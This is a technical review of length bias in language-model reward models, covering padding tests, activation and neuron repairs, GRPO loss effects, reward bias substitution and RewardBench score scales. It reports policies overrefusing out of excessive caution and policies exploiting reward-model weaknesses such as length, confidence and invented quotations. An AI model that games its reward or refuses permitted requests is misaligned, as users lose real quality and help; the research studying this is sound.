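On RewardBench 2, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, scores from the Skywork Llama and AllenAI models tend to rise with answer length. The Spearman rank correlation between score and length is 0.267 for the Skywork Llama model and 0.369 for the AllenAI model, which penalised padding most. These models seem to both favour and penalise long answers.

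A reward model can lower an answer's score for padding even when its scores correlate positively with length, because a correlation over a mixed set of answers also reflects whatever else tends to accompany length. Suppose a model scores each answer at its true quality minus half a point for every 100 words beyond the first 100. Three answers of 100, 200 and 300 words have true qualities of 1, 2 and 3. Their scores are 1, 1.5 and 2, so score and length have a correlation of +1, yet padding the first answer to 200 words would lower its score from 1 to 0.5. The correlation is positive because quality rises faster with length than the penalty does. Prompt offsets can have the same effect.

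Comparing only answers to the same prompt removes the offsets but not the differences in quality. Among 64 sampled answers to each GSM8K question, the Skywork Llama model's average correlation between score and length was 0.022, practically zero, although padding lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. The sampled answers differ in content as well as length, and most are probably shorter than a solution padded to nearly three times its original length. A developer therefore has to test padded answers to find out whether a policy could gain or lose reward by padding.

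### Removing a direction from the activations

Before a reward model outputs a score, its last layer represents the answer as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called activations. The repair in *One Bias After Another* assumes that padding shifts these activations in roughly the same direction for every answer, and removes that direction:

1. Run the reward model on padded and concise correct answers to the same questions, and record the activations at the last token of each answer.
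2. Average the activations of the padded answers, and separately those of the concise answers.
3. Subtract the concise average from the padded average and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction $p$.
4. For every new answer with activations $h$, remove the part that lies along $p$ and compute the score from what remains.

In symbols, the last step replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

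If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, $r = w \cdot h + b$, the new score is

$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

Here $p \cdot h$ measures how far the answer lies in the padded direction, and $w \cdot p$ is the number of points the reward model gives for each unit of it. The model rewards padding if $w \cdot p$ is positive and penalises it if $w \cdot p$ is negative. The same subtraction corrects both biases, so there is no need to determine in advance which one a model has.

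Suppose there are only two activations, the first for correctness, with weight 1, and the second for padding, with weight −0.5. A padded correct answer with activations (2.2, 4) scores 0.2, while a concise wrong answer with activations (1.5, 1) scores 1.0 and ranks higher. If we remove the padding activation, the scores become 2.2 and 1.5, and the correct answer ranks higher.

Both averages cover the same questions, so subtracting one from the other cancels effects specific to each question. Calibration by curve fitting doesn't cancel these effects. On the questions used to find the direction, the repair also makes the average scores of padded and concise answers exactly equal, because the whole difference between the averages lies along $p$. Scores within individual pairs can still differ, so padding can still have some effect on accuracy.

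| Reward model | Concise correct, after repair | Padded correct, after repair | Remaining effect of padding | RewardBench 2 correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | +0.8 points | 0.611, 0.067 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | −5.5 points | 0.267, 0.305 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | −3.0 points | 0.465, 0.496 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | −3.1 points | 0.296, 0.305 |
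| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | −6.4 points | 0.369, 0.441 |

The repair removed about three quarters of the penalty in three of the newer models. In the Skywork Llama model, it removed only about a quarter, and the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model lost almost all of its bias, but the repaired model's accuracy was at chance level.

The last column shows that a direction learned from school mathematics also affects scores on other subjects. DeBERTa's correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the newer models the correlation rose, as it should when a length penalty disappears, though only the AllenAI model's increase was clearly significant. The paper's confidence interval for the Skywork Llama model, 0.256 to 0.298, excludes its estimate of 0.305, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. A developer who aimed for a pooled correlation of zero would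 have concluded that the repair made four of the five models worse.

The models' average overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the AllenAI model's fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The researchers call this non-inferior, but their test allows a loss of up to five percentage points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

The researchers separately checked how much information about padding a single direction contains. They trained a simple classifier to tell padded from concise answers by their activations, removed the direction it used and trained another. The second classifier ranked a random padded answer above a random concise one 51% of the time for the AllenAI model, which is close to chance, and 77% of the time for the smallest Skywork model. Yet after the repair, padding had less effect in that Skywork model than in AllenAI's, which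 suggests that a reward model can retain information about length without using it much in the score.

The method works less well when the unwanted feature is closely linked to a useful one. The researchers also tried to remove a direction for agreeing with an answer the user suggests. On GSM8K questions, wrong suggestions then swayed the AllenAI model more often (88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%), while correct suggestions helped it far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

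### Choosing the best of 64 answers

The researchers tested whether the repair improves the answers a user would receive. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K questions, and each reward model chose one answer per prompt, with and without the repair. The table's win rates compare the repaired model's choices with the original model's, after AlpacaEval's correction for length, so 50% means no improvement.

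| Reward model | AlpacaEval within-prompt correlation, before and after | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K within-prompt correlation, before and after | GSM8K accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168, 0.005 | 54.4% | 0.297, −0.005 | 32.8%, 36.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134, 0.087 | 51.5% | 0.022, −0.007 | 68.3%, 68.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088, 0.041 | 51.8% | −0.024, −0.013 | 65.8%, 65.7% |
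| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065, 0.032 | 51.7% | −0.005, −0.008 | 71.9%, 71.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061, −0.011 | 46.2% | 0.030, 0.001 | 71.5%, 71.3% |

On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, entirely because of the DeBERTa model. The newer models had almost no preference for length among ordinary samples, so the repair had little to correct. Their penalty for padding should matter more when candidates differ widely in length, for instance because several models wrote them, or when reinforcement learning can change answer length.

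On AlpacaEval, the repair slightly improved the choices of four models but made the AllenAI model's choices worse, even though its correlation moved closer to zero. The way the researchers built the direction for this test may explain the worse choices. The padded mathematics solutions didn't work well for open-ended chat, so the researchers used the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 other prompts, without holding the content fixed. If the longer answers were also more complete, the direction would include some of that quality, and removing the direction would make the reward model less accurate.

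### Editing neurons

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026), Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida intervened on individual neurons. They scored 500 RewardBench items and measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with the answer's length. They then fixed each of the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at its median value whenever the reward model scored an answer. They did the same for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt.

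Fixing a neuron's activation prevents it from responding to length, but also to anything else it encodes. The selection relies on a correlation with length over mixed answers, so a neuron that responds to thorough explanations or difficult prompts can qualify as a length neuron. Selecting neurons with padded pairs would have been stricter.

The effect on length preference was small. Two older reward models labeled pairs for DPO. One of them, FsfairX, marked the longer answer as preferred in 63.2% of pairs before the intervention and 63.4% after. With the other, a 2-billion-parameter version of GRM, the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. The number of edited neurons may explain the difference. The search for the best settings selected about 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of the total) but only 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%).

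Policies trained on the new labels still did somewhat better. For Llama 3 8B with FsfairX labels, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.8% to 39.5%, and the plain win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%. A fixed length penalty raised the length-controlled rate to 44.0% but lowered the plain rate to 46.9%. Shinoda and colleagues say their method's main advantage is that it avoids this trade-off. However, FsfairX's preference for long answers didn't change, so a weaker preference can't explain the improvement, and gains of under two points could be due to chance.

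Their other test, RM-Bench, is similar to the padded-answer experiment but came earlier. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the "easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the incorrect answer does. One of the best reward models of 2024 was right in only 46.6% of the hard comparisons, worse than guessing. A model whose scores didn't depend on style should do equally well on both kinds. But the detailed versions also contain more content, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

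FsfairX originally scored 88.4% on the easy comparisons and 49.8% on the hard ones. Fixing the neurons barely changed these scores, to 89.0% and 49.0%. Calibration by curve fitting lowered the easy score to 59.6% and raised the hard score to 80.1%, so the corrected model now penalised elaborate answers. The padded answers revealed the same kind of reversed bias in newer models, but in FsfairX it came from a correction applied after training.

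Most of the neurons that Shinoda and colleagues identified are in the early layers. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, and found that the features most sensitive to Markdown formatting were also concentrated in the first few layers. Suppressing ten of them raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Reward models may therefore detect surface style well before the final layer, where the other repair removes its length direction.

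### Beyond school mathematics

The clearest evidence for the reversed bias comes from GSM8K, where a program can check the result and a padded solution is no more correct than a concise one. *One Bias After Another* acknowledges that the balance between length and correctness is harder to measure in answers that no program can check. Its AlpacaEval results depend on an automatic judge and on a direction built from answers whose content wasn't controlled, so they can't show that the newer models penalise padding in open-ended writing.

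The paper also goes no further than best-of-N sampling and does not train a policy with a repaired reward model. Lamparth and colleagues classify its method as a repair that targets a single feature, and warn that a policy may respond by exploiting a different feature.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did train policies in *BiasReducer*, using a closely related repair. Removing a direction from the activations gives the same scores as removing it once from the weights, because $w \cdot h' = (w - (w \cdot p)\,p) \cdot h$. They edit the weights this way for several features, including length, confidence and flattery, and tune the strength of each edit. They object to earlier methods that apply one fixed correction to a bias chosen in advance, so they select the edits separately for each dataset. The selection depends partly on how strongly scores vary with a feature across the whole dataset,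 so prompt offsets can influence it.

In their GRPO experiment, Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with an unedited Mistral-based reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated answer quality at 4.53 out of 10 with the edited model and 4.29 with the unedited one. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edited model also led to shorter answers (291 words against 318), with no difference in quality. The edits covered several features at once, so these results can't be attributed to the length edit alone. The unedited reward model had also made answers longer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a newer model whose original fault was to penalise length.

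## A length penalty that made answers overconfident

Researchers have mostly judged fixes for length bias by whether answers became shorter and whether a judge still rated them well. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty and measured traits that the penalty was not meant to affect. The answers became shorter, but the policy got more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence in its answers.

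### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The reward model was the Skywork Llama model from the padded-answer tests. Lamparth and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, sampling four answers of at most 256 tokens to each prompt, with $\beta = 0.02$. They subtracted a charge for length from the reward model's score:

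$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{len}(y)}{100}.$$

At $\lambda = 8$, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 150-token answer loses 12, so the longer answer gets a higher penalized reward only if the reward model scores it more than 4 points higher. The researchers used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

They measured length on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. To test factual knowledge, they asked each policy 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the reference answers. They also asked each policy 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

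| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

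Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, computed over groups of answers with similar confidence. The row below it gives the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 50% would mean that confidence carries no information about whether an answer is correct.

Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, answers became 17% shorter. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the policy became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. All these changes are statistically significant, but the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52% at $\lambda = 8$, compared with 53% to 58% at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 4$, confidence and accuracy change in the same directions, but the changes are too small to be sure of with four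 seeds.

A developer who had checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty harmless. The researchers also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not the users are right. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policy gave it up 65% of the time before training, and 58%, 65% and 60% after training at the three values of $\lambda$. These figures show no consistent effect of the penalty.

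### What the unpenalised runs rule out

The overconfidence at $\lambda = 8$ must come from the length penalty rather than from reinforcement learning with a learned reward model alone. The runs with $\lambda = 0$ used the same starting model, reward model, prompts, algorithm and number of steps, and they left confidence and accuracy almost exactly where they had been before training.

These runs don't show how the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy stopped hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add length, and earlier work they cite found that reward models give the same answer a higher score when its stated confidence is higher. A policy that drops its hedges would then incur a smaller penalty and might also get a higher reward. The researchers didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after training. They propose regressing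 scores on confidence among answers to the same prompt, with length held fixed.

The explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, since dropping a hedge from a trivia answer doesn't make the answer wrong. Trivia answers are also just a few words long, so the penalty gave the policy little reason to change them. The penalty may have damaged the policy's factual recall more generally, as another penalty of similar strength might have done. A run with a penalty on an unrelated feature would help separate these possibilities. More frequent refusals could also have lowered accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues consider this unlikely, but they didn't count refusals.

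The choice of reward model also limits how far the result generalises. This Skywork model already scored padded answers lower, and training without the penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so the penalty had little length bias to correct. The experiment is weaker evidence about reward models that strongly favour long answers, where a moderate penalty might bring the reward closer to quality.

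Some evidence from other groups supports parts of the account. In an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, the same Skywork model rewarded 10 of 17 tested features that a strong language model rated unfavourably, including invented quotations and triple spaces between words. A policy trained with this reward model can therefore exploit other weaknesses, although the audit didn't cover confidence. Miao and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters using PPO with a length penalty. The win rate still fell late in training, and the policies had begun to refuse requests out of excessive caution, but they didn't compare these refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

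The GRPO result comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded all the trivia answers. Three of the five researchers also wrote *One Bias After Another*, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

### How removing one bias can change another

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure reward bias substitution. It can occur because the features that a reward model wrongly favours are correlated with one another and with quality. A simplified version of the mathematical model in their proofs shows how.

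Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and people care only about quality. Under the starting model, each feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ then shifts the average of each feature by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the starting model's longer answers tend to hedge more and to be better, so that length has a covariance of −0.5 with confidence and +0.5 with quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

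With the original reward, average confidence shifts by $-0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5$, where the three terms come from length, confidence and quality. If we remove length from the reward, the first term disappears and the shift is 1. The other features change in the same way:

| Shift in the average | Original reward | Length removed from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
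| Quality | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With the length penalty, answers no longer grow longer, but they become worse and more confident than under the original reward. While the reward for confidence is the same as before, the penalty has removed the reward for length, which favoured answers that happened to contain more hedges and more substance.

The same reward model and correction can give the opposite result with a different starting model. If that model's longer answers tend to be worse, with a covariance of −0.5 between length and quality, and length is unrelated to confidence, then removing length from the reward raises the shift in quality from 0.5 to 1.0 and does not affect confidence.

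To find out whether real answers show such correlations, the researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had already judged that these users were in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, though only training can show whether it does. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict, the verdict had no reliable connection with the length of their longer answer, and the penalty didn't clearly increase sycophancy in the GRPO runs.

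### What tests on a fixed set of answers miss

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, for instance by counting how often it picks the better one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one. They keep the reward model, the correction, the test answers, the true quality of every answer and $\beta$ the same, and change only the starting model. They then construct four starting models with different outcomes:

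- The repair improves quality and leaves the other unwanted features alone.
- It improves quality but changes another unwanted feature.
- It lowers quality and changes another unwanted feature.
- It lowers quality without changing another unwanted feature.

The test set is the same in all four cases, so every score computed from it is also the same, including accuracy, win rate and correlation with length. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. More test answers of the same kind don't help tell the cases apart, because the missing information is about what the policy will write after training.

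The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded on the starting model's answers, that no measured feature duplicates others, and that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The test answers in the proof also come from a different source than the starting model. If they came from the starting model and the tester knew $\beta$, weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling the weights for each prompt would estimate how the trained policy behaves. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

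This result shows that fixed tests can mislead, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. Such a test is useful for a first selection, but it can't show that a particular repair was safe.

The definition of substitution is also broader than the name suggests. It includes any change in another unwanted feature when quality fails to improve. In the proof's example, the second unwanted feature decreases. A repair can therefore count as substitution even if it does not lead the policy to exploit a new weakness.

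The proposed remedy is to test on the answers of policies trained with the original and the repaired reward model. A second theorem states that the changes in true quality and in the other unwanted features between these policies are enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short, since those changes define the outcomes. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following:

- Use both versions of the reward model for best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning.
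- Measure quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.
- Repeat the test with a second starting model from a different line.
- Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the repair, because a change in spread acts like a change in $\beta$.

The theorem takes true quality as given, which makes it hard to apply to tasks without reference answers. TriviaQA has reference answers, but a developer who wants to know whether advice has become worse must rely on people or another model, and either may share the reward model's biases. The developer must also decide which features to measure. The researchers acknowledge that finding no side effects only rules them out for the features measured. Their own GRPO experiment used one starting model, although they recommend two.

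### A survey of thirty repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, including most of the fixes for length bias discussed above. To count as a certified success, a work had to show that the trained or filtered policy's answers improved in true quality and that the other unwanted features on a stated list did not change. None of the 30 works reported enough evidence to meet this standard.

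For five works, quality fell in at least one setting. Two of these findings come from the researchers' own retest of post-hoc calibration and the method from *One Bias After Another*. A third concerns the length term that Park and colleagues added to DPO. On Reddit summaries at $\beta = 0.05$, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45% or 44%, depending on the strength of the term. Park and colleagues called the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. With 256 prompts, a drop of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence for a single planned comparison, but it is weaker here because Park and colleagues tested several settings, each with one training run.

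Another twelve works reported better answers but didn't measure the full list of other features. One is the fitted-curve method of Zhao and colleagues, who tested their DPO policies on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. None of the three measures whether the policy's confidence matches its accuracy. The remaining thirteen either didn't measure how the repair affected the policy's quality or didn't separate its effect from those of other changes.

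The criterion is demanding, and a repair can fail it without doing harm. Many of the twelve may have been successes. A repair may change a minor feature while greatly improving the answers, and a developer could reasonably accept that trade. More usefully, the survey found that none of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO runs.

### Longer wrong answers from the GRPO loss

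Answers can also grow longer in reinforcement learning when the reward has no length bias at all. One possible cause lies in the way GRPO spreads an answer's reward over its tokens. Let $A_i$ be the advantage of answer $i$, meaning its reward standardised within the group. If we leave out the clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO updates the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

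where $G$ is the number of answers in the group.

If two wrong answers to a mathematics problem are 100 and 400 tokens long and each has an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.0025 in the long one. The update therefore discourages the short wrong answer more strongly. If both answers are correct and have an advantage of +1, the update favours the shorter one. Over many steps, wrong answers should tend to get longer and correct answers shorter.

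*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek trained this model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and many people took the growing length as a sign that it was learning to reason. The paper finds a similar division by length in several open-source implementations of PPO.

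Wrong answers have more influence when problems are hard. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that the loss then favors longer answers until the model can solve most of the problems. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested the role of wrong answers with a simpler training method and found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than a model trained only on correct ones.

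The observed effect can be small. In *R²PO* (2026), the average wrong answer on 100 GSM8K questions grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. Wrong answers were already much longer before training, perhaps because harder problems take more steps. Evidence for the effect therefore has to show that the loss widened the gap. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) observes that wrong answers are longer than correct ones for a small Qwen model trained with GRPO, which is not enough by itself to show this.

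*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect probably matters little in GRPO, because correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to a typical update. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. In GSPO, correct answers come to dominate the updates, and the same division by length makes answers shorter.

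Developers can remove this cause by changing the loss. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its own answer. Dr. GRPO, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), drops the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation.

The same arithmetic applies with a learned reward model, where answers that score below the group's average take the place of wrong answers. So a developer who sees answers get longer under GRPO can't conclude that the reward model favours length without checking the loss.

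### Longer reasoning that earns a checkable reward

A policy may also write more because the extra text helps it find the right answer. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems when it writes 200 tokens and 70% when it writes 800, which gives it room to check its steps and try a second method. If a program gives one point for a correct result and nothing otherwise, the average reward is 0.4 for the short answers and 0.7 for the long ones. Reinforcement learning will favour the long ones, although the program does not score length. Restating a finished solution would earn nothing extra.

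Lamparth and colleagues cite work showing that reasoning models backtrack, explore alternatives and express uncertainty more often than other models, and that answers get longer during reinforcement learning as this exploration increases. One way to check whether the added length is useful is to limit tokens at test time. If accuracy falls, the model needed at least some of the extra text. If accuracy stays the same, the growth is more likely due to the loss or some other cause.

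A length penalty can do harm when the extra text is useful. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 points per 100 tokens would reduce the average reward to 0.2 for the short answers and −0.1 for the long ones, so the policy would learn to write short answers even though fewer of them would be correct. Yuan and colleagues found that applying a length penalty throughout training reduced the performance of reasoning models and could make their reasoning collapse.

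## One test set and many score ranges: RewardBench

In Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO runs, a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens shortened the average answer by only 8%. But a penalty of about half a point per 100 tokens was enough to spoil Huang and colleagues' ranking with internlm2-7b-reward. The experiments differ in other ways too, but they suggest that a point from one reward model can be worth many times a point from another.

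Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) ran more than 80 reward models on the same answers in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, so they could observe such differences directly. Their benchmark, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The prompts cover ordinary chat, trick questions, safety, mathematics and code. In many pairs the worse answer has a definite fault, such as a bug.

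The researchers also recorded the scores themselves. In their view, a reward model with an added scoring layer should ideally produce scores close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which is convenient for reinforcement learning. Few of the models had normally distributed scores, even fewer had scores centred on zero, and none had both. The scores of DPO-trained models were all large negative numbers.

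Lambert and colleagues explain the negative numbers by saying that DPO scores are sums of log probabilities over the whole answer. This explains their size better than their sign. If a policy gives 200 tokens an average log probability of −1, the sum is −200. Such a sum can never be positive, but the implicit reward subtracts the reference model's sum from it and so can have either sign. If the reference model's sum is −190, the reward is −10, and if it is −210, the reward is +10. The scores may be negative because DPO can make both answers in a pair less probable, as Im and colleagues showed.

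More recent work says little about score ranges. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on answers in different styles, but all three of its measures depend only on the order of the scores. NVIDIA gives no range in its description of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, but warns users that a higher score means a better answer only among answers to the same prompt.

### Four kinds of number

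Some of the variety arises because reward models produce different kinds of number.

| Output | What determines the number | Meaning of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | Choices between two answers to the same prompt | A factor of 2.7 in the predicted odds of preference |
| Rating on a fixed scale | Ratings that people gave to single answers | One step on the annotators' scale |
| DPO log ratio | Answer probabilities under the policy and the reference model | A factor of 2.7 in the ratio of those probabilities |
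| Written grade | The grade that a general language model writes on request | One step on the scale in the instructions |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and choices for the same pairs of answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-step scale, which the reward models learned as 0 to 4. Annotators then chose between the two answers and said whether their choice was slightly better, better or much better.

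A reward model that predicts ratings is trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the annotators' rating. If an answer has a rating of 3, a prediction of 3 gives a loss of 0 and a prediction of 103 gives a loss of 10,000, so the model can't add an arbitrary constant to every score for a prompt without increasing its loss. But ratings are only comparable across prompts if annotators hold a sonnet and a recipe to the same standard. Ratings are also coarse. In 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

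A rating step also doesn't convert into a fixed number of Bradley-Terry points. The ratings differed by one step in 58% of the pairs with a slight preference, and by three or four steps in 93% of the pairs with a strong preference. These differences don't measure the percentage of annotators who would choose the higher-rated answer, and the rating model doesn't learn to predict it.

Scoring answers with a DPO model requires the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues scored answers with 14 DPO models using only the policy's probabilities, accuracy fell by between 4.5 and 18 percentage points. With a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. RewardBench compares log ratios without multiplying them by $\beta$. This can't change which answer scores higher, but at $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 10 between two log ratios is a gap of only 1 on the Bradley-Terry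 scale.

Written grades have a familiar scale but often produce ties. Zhou and Li tested several scoring methods with one general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model graded each answer separately, it got only 43.8% of pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Another method, labelled "Verifier", reached 66.8% with the same model. Ties probably explain the lower figure, because the benchmark counts them as errors and a model that grades in whole numbers will often give two decent answers the same grade.

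Some reward models don't score single answers. PairRM, for instance, takes two answers together and compares them, so Lambert and colleagues left it out of their score distributions.

### What the offset does to a distribution

Even among reward models of the same kind, the free prompt offset makes the average and spread of the scores hard to interpret. Suppose two Bradley-Terry models each score two answers to two prompts. The first model gives scores of 3 and 1 for both prompts. The second gives 3 and 1 for the first prompt, but −7 and −9 for the second. The models predict exactly the same preferences, yet the first has an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 5.1. Both differences come from the offset on the second prompt, so the second model's lower average doesn't reflect a stricter standard, and its wider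 spread doesn't make it better at telling good answers from bad.

The average gap between better and worse answers is more informative, because both averages contain one answer to every prompt, so the offsets cancel. Lambert and colleagues noticed a large gap for some strong reward models, including Starling and UltraRM. But a large average gap doesn't guarantee accuracy on difficult pairs. On the harder chat questions, no Starling or UltraRM model got more than 59% of pairs right, while ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best open model on RewardBench at the time, got 77%. Each model also has its own score scale, so a large gap may only reflect a wide scale.

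### Where the score scale comes from

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers and 73 choose the first. The Bradley-Terry gap that fits their choices is $\log(0.73/0.27) = 1.0$. If a second group of 100 compares the same two answers more carefully and 88 choose the first, the gap is $\log(0.88/0.12) = 2.0$. Both gaps correctly describe the annotators who produced the labels.

If $d$ is the difference in quality between the two answers and $s$ is the amount of noise in the annotators' judgements, the probability of choosing the first answer and the resulting gap are

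$$P = \sigma(d/s), \qquad r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = d/s.$$

A Bradley-Terry score therefore measures quality in units of annotator noise. With $d = 2$, a noise level of 2 gives a gap of 1, and a noise level of 1 gives a gap of 2.

The rate at which two annotators agree is not the same as the share who choose the better answer. The WebGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If a share $p$ of annotators chooses the first answer, two random annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Assuming that all pairs are equally hard to judge, 73% agreement means $p$ is about 84%, which gives a gap of 1.65 rather than 1.0.

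Developers can also change the scale when they process the labels. If 73% of annotators prefer the first answer, the majority of three annotators will prefer it about 82% of the time. A reward model trained on majority votes should therefore learn a gap of 1.5 where one trained on individual votes would learn 1.0. Wang and colleagues combined the three most similar judgements of each pair, then removed pairs on which the annotators still disagreed widely or had no overall preference. Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's $\kappa$, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Such filtering makes labels more reliable, but it should also widen the score gaps.

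When the labels for a certain kind of pair always favour the same answer, further training can keep reducing the Bradley-Terry loss by moving the two scores apart. The loss is 0.13 when the gap between the scores is 2, 0.018 when it is 4 and 0.0003 when it is 8. The scale of the scores therefore depends partly on when the developers stop training.

The choice of loss matters as well. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using the stated strength of a preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With $\Delta$ as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the two losses are

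$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \quad \text{(margin)}, \qquad -m \log \sigma(\Delta) \quad \text{(scaled)}.$$

When the winner of a pair is much better and already scores two points higher, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.12, compared with 0.36 for the scaled loss and 0.73 for the margin loss. The margin loss still pushes with a strength of 0.5 when the gap reaches three points, so it should produce a wider score scale. Yet the reward models trained from scratch with the ordinary and margin losses had the same overall accuracy on RewardBench, 91.5%. A developer who saw only this figure would have no reason to expect their scores to differ in scale.

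### A wider scale acts like a weaker penalty

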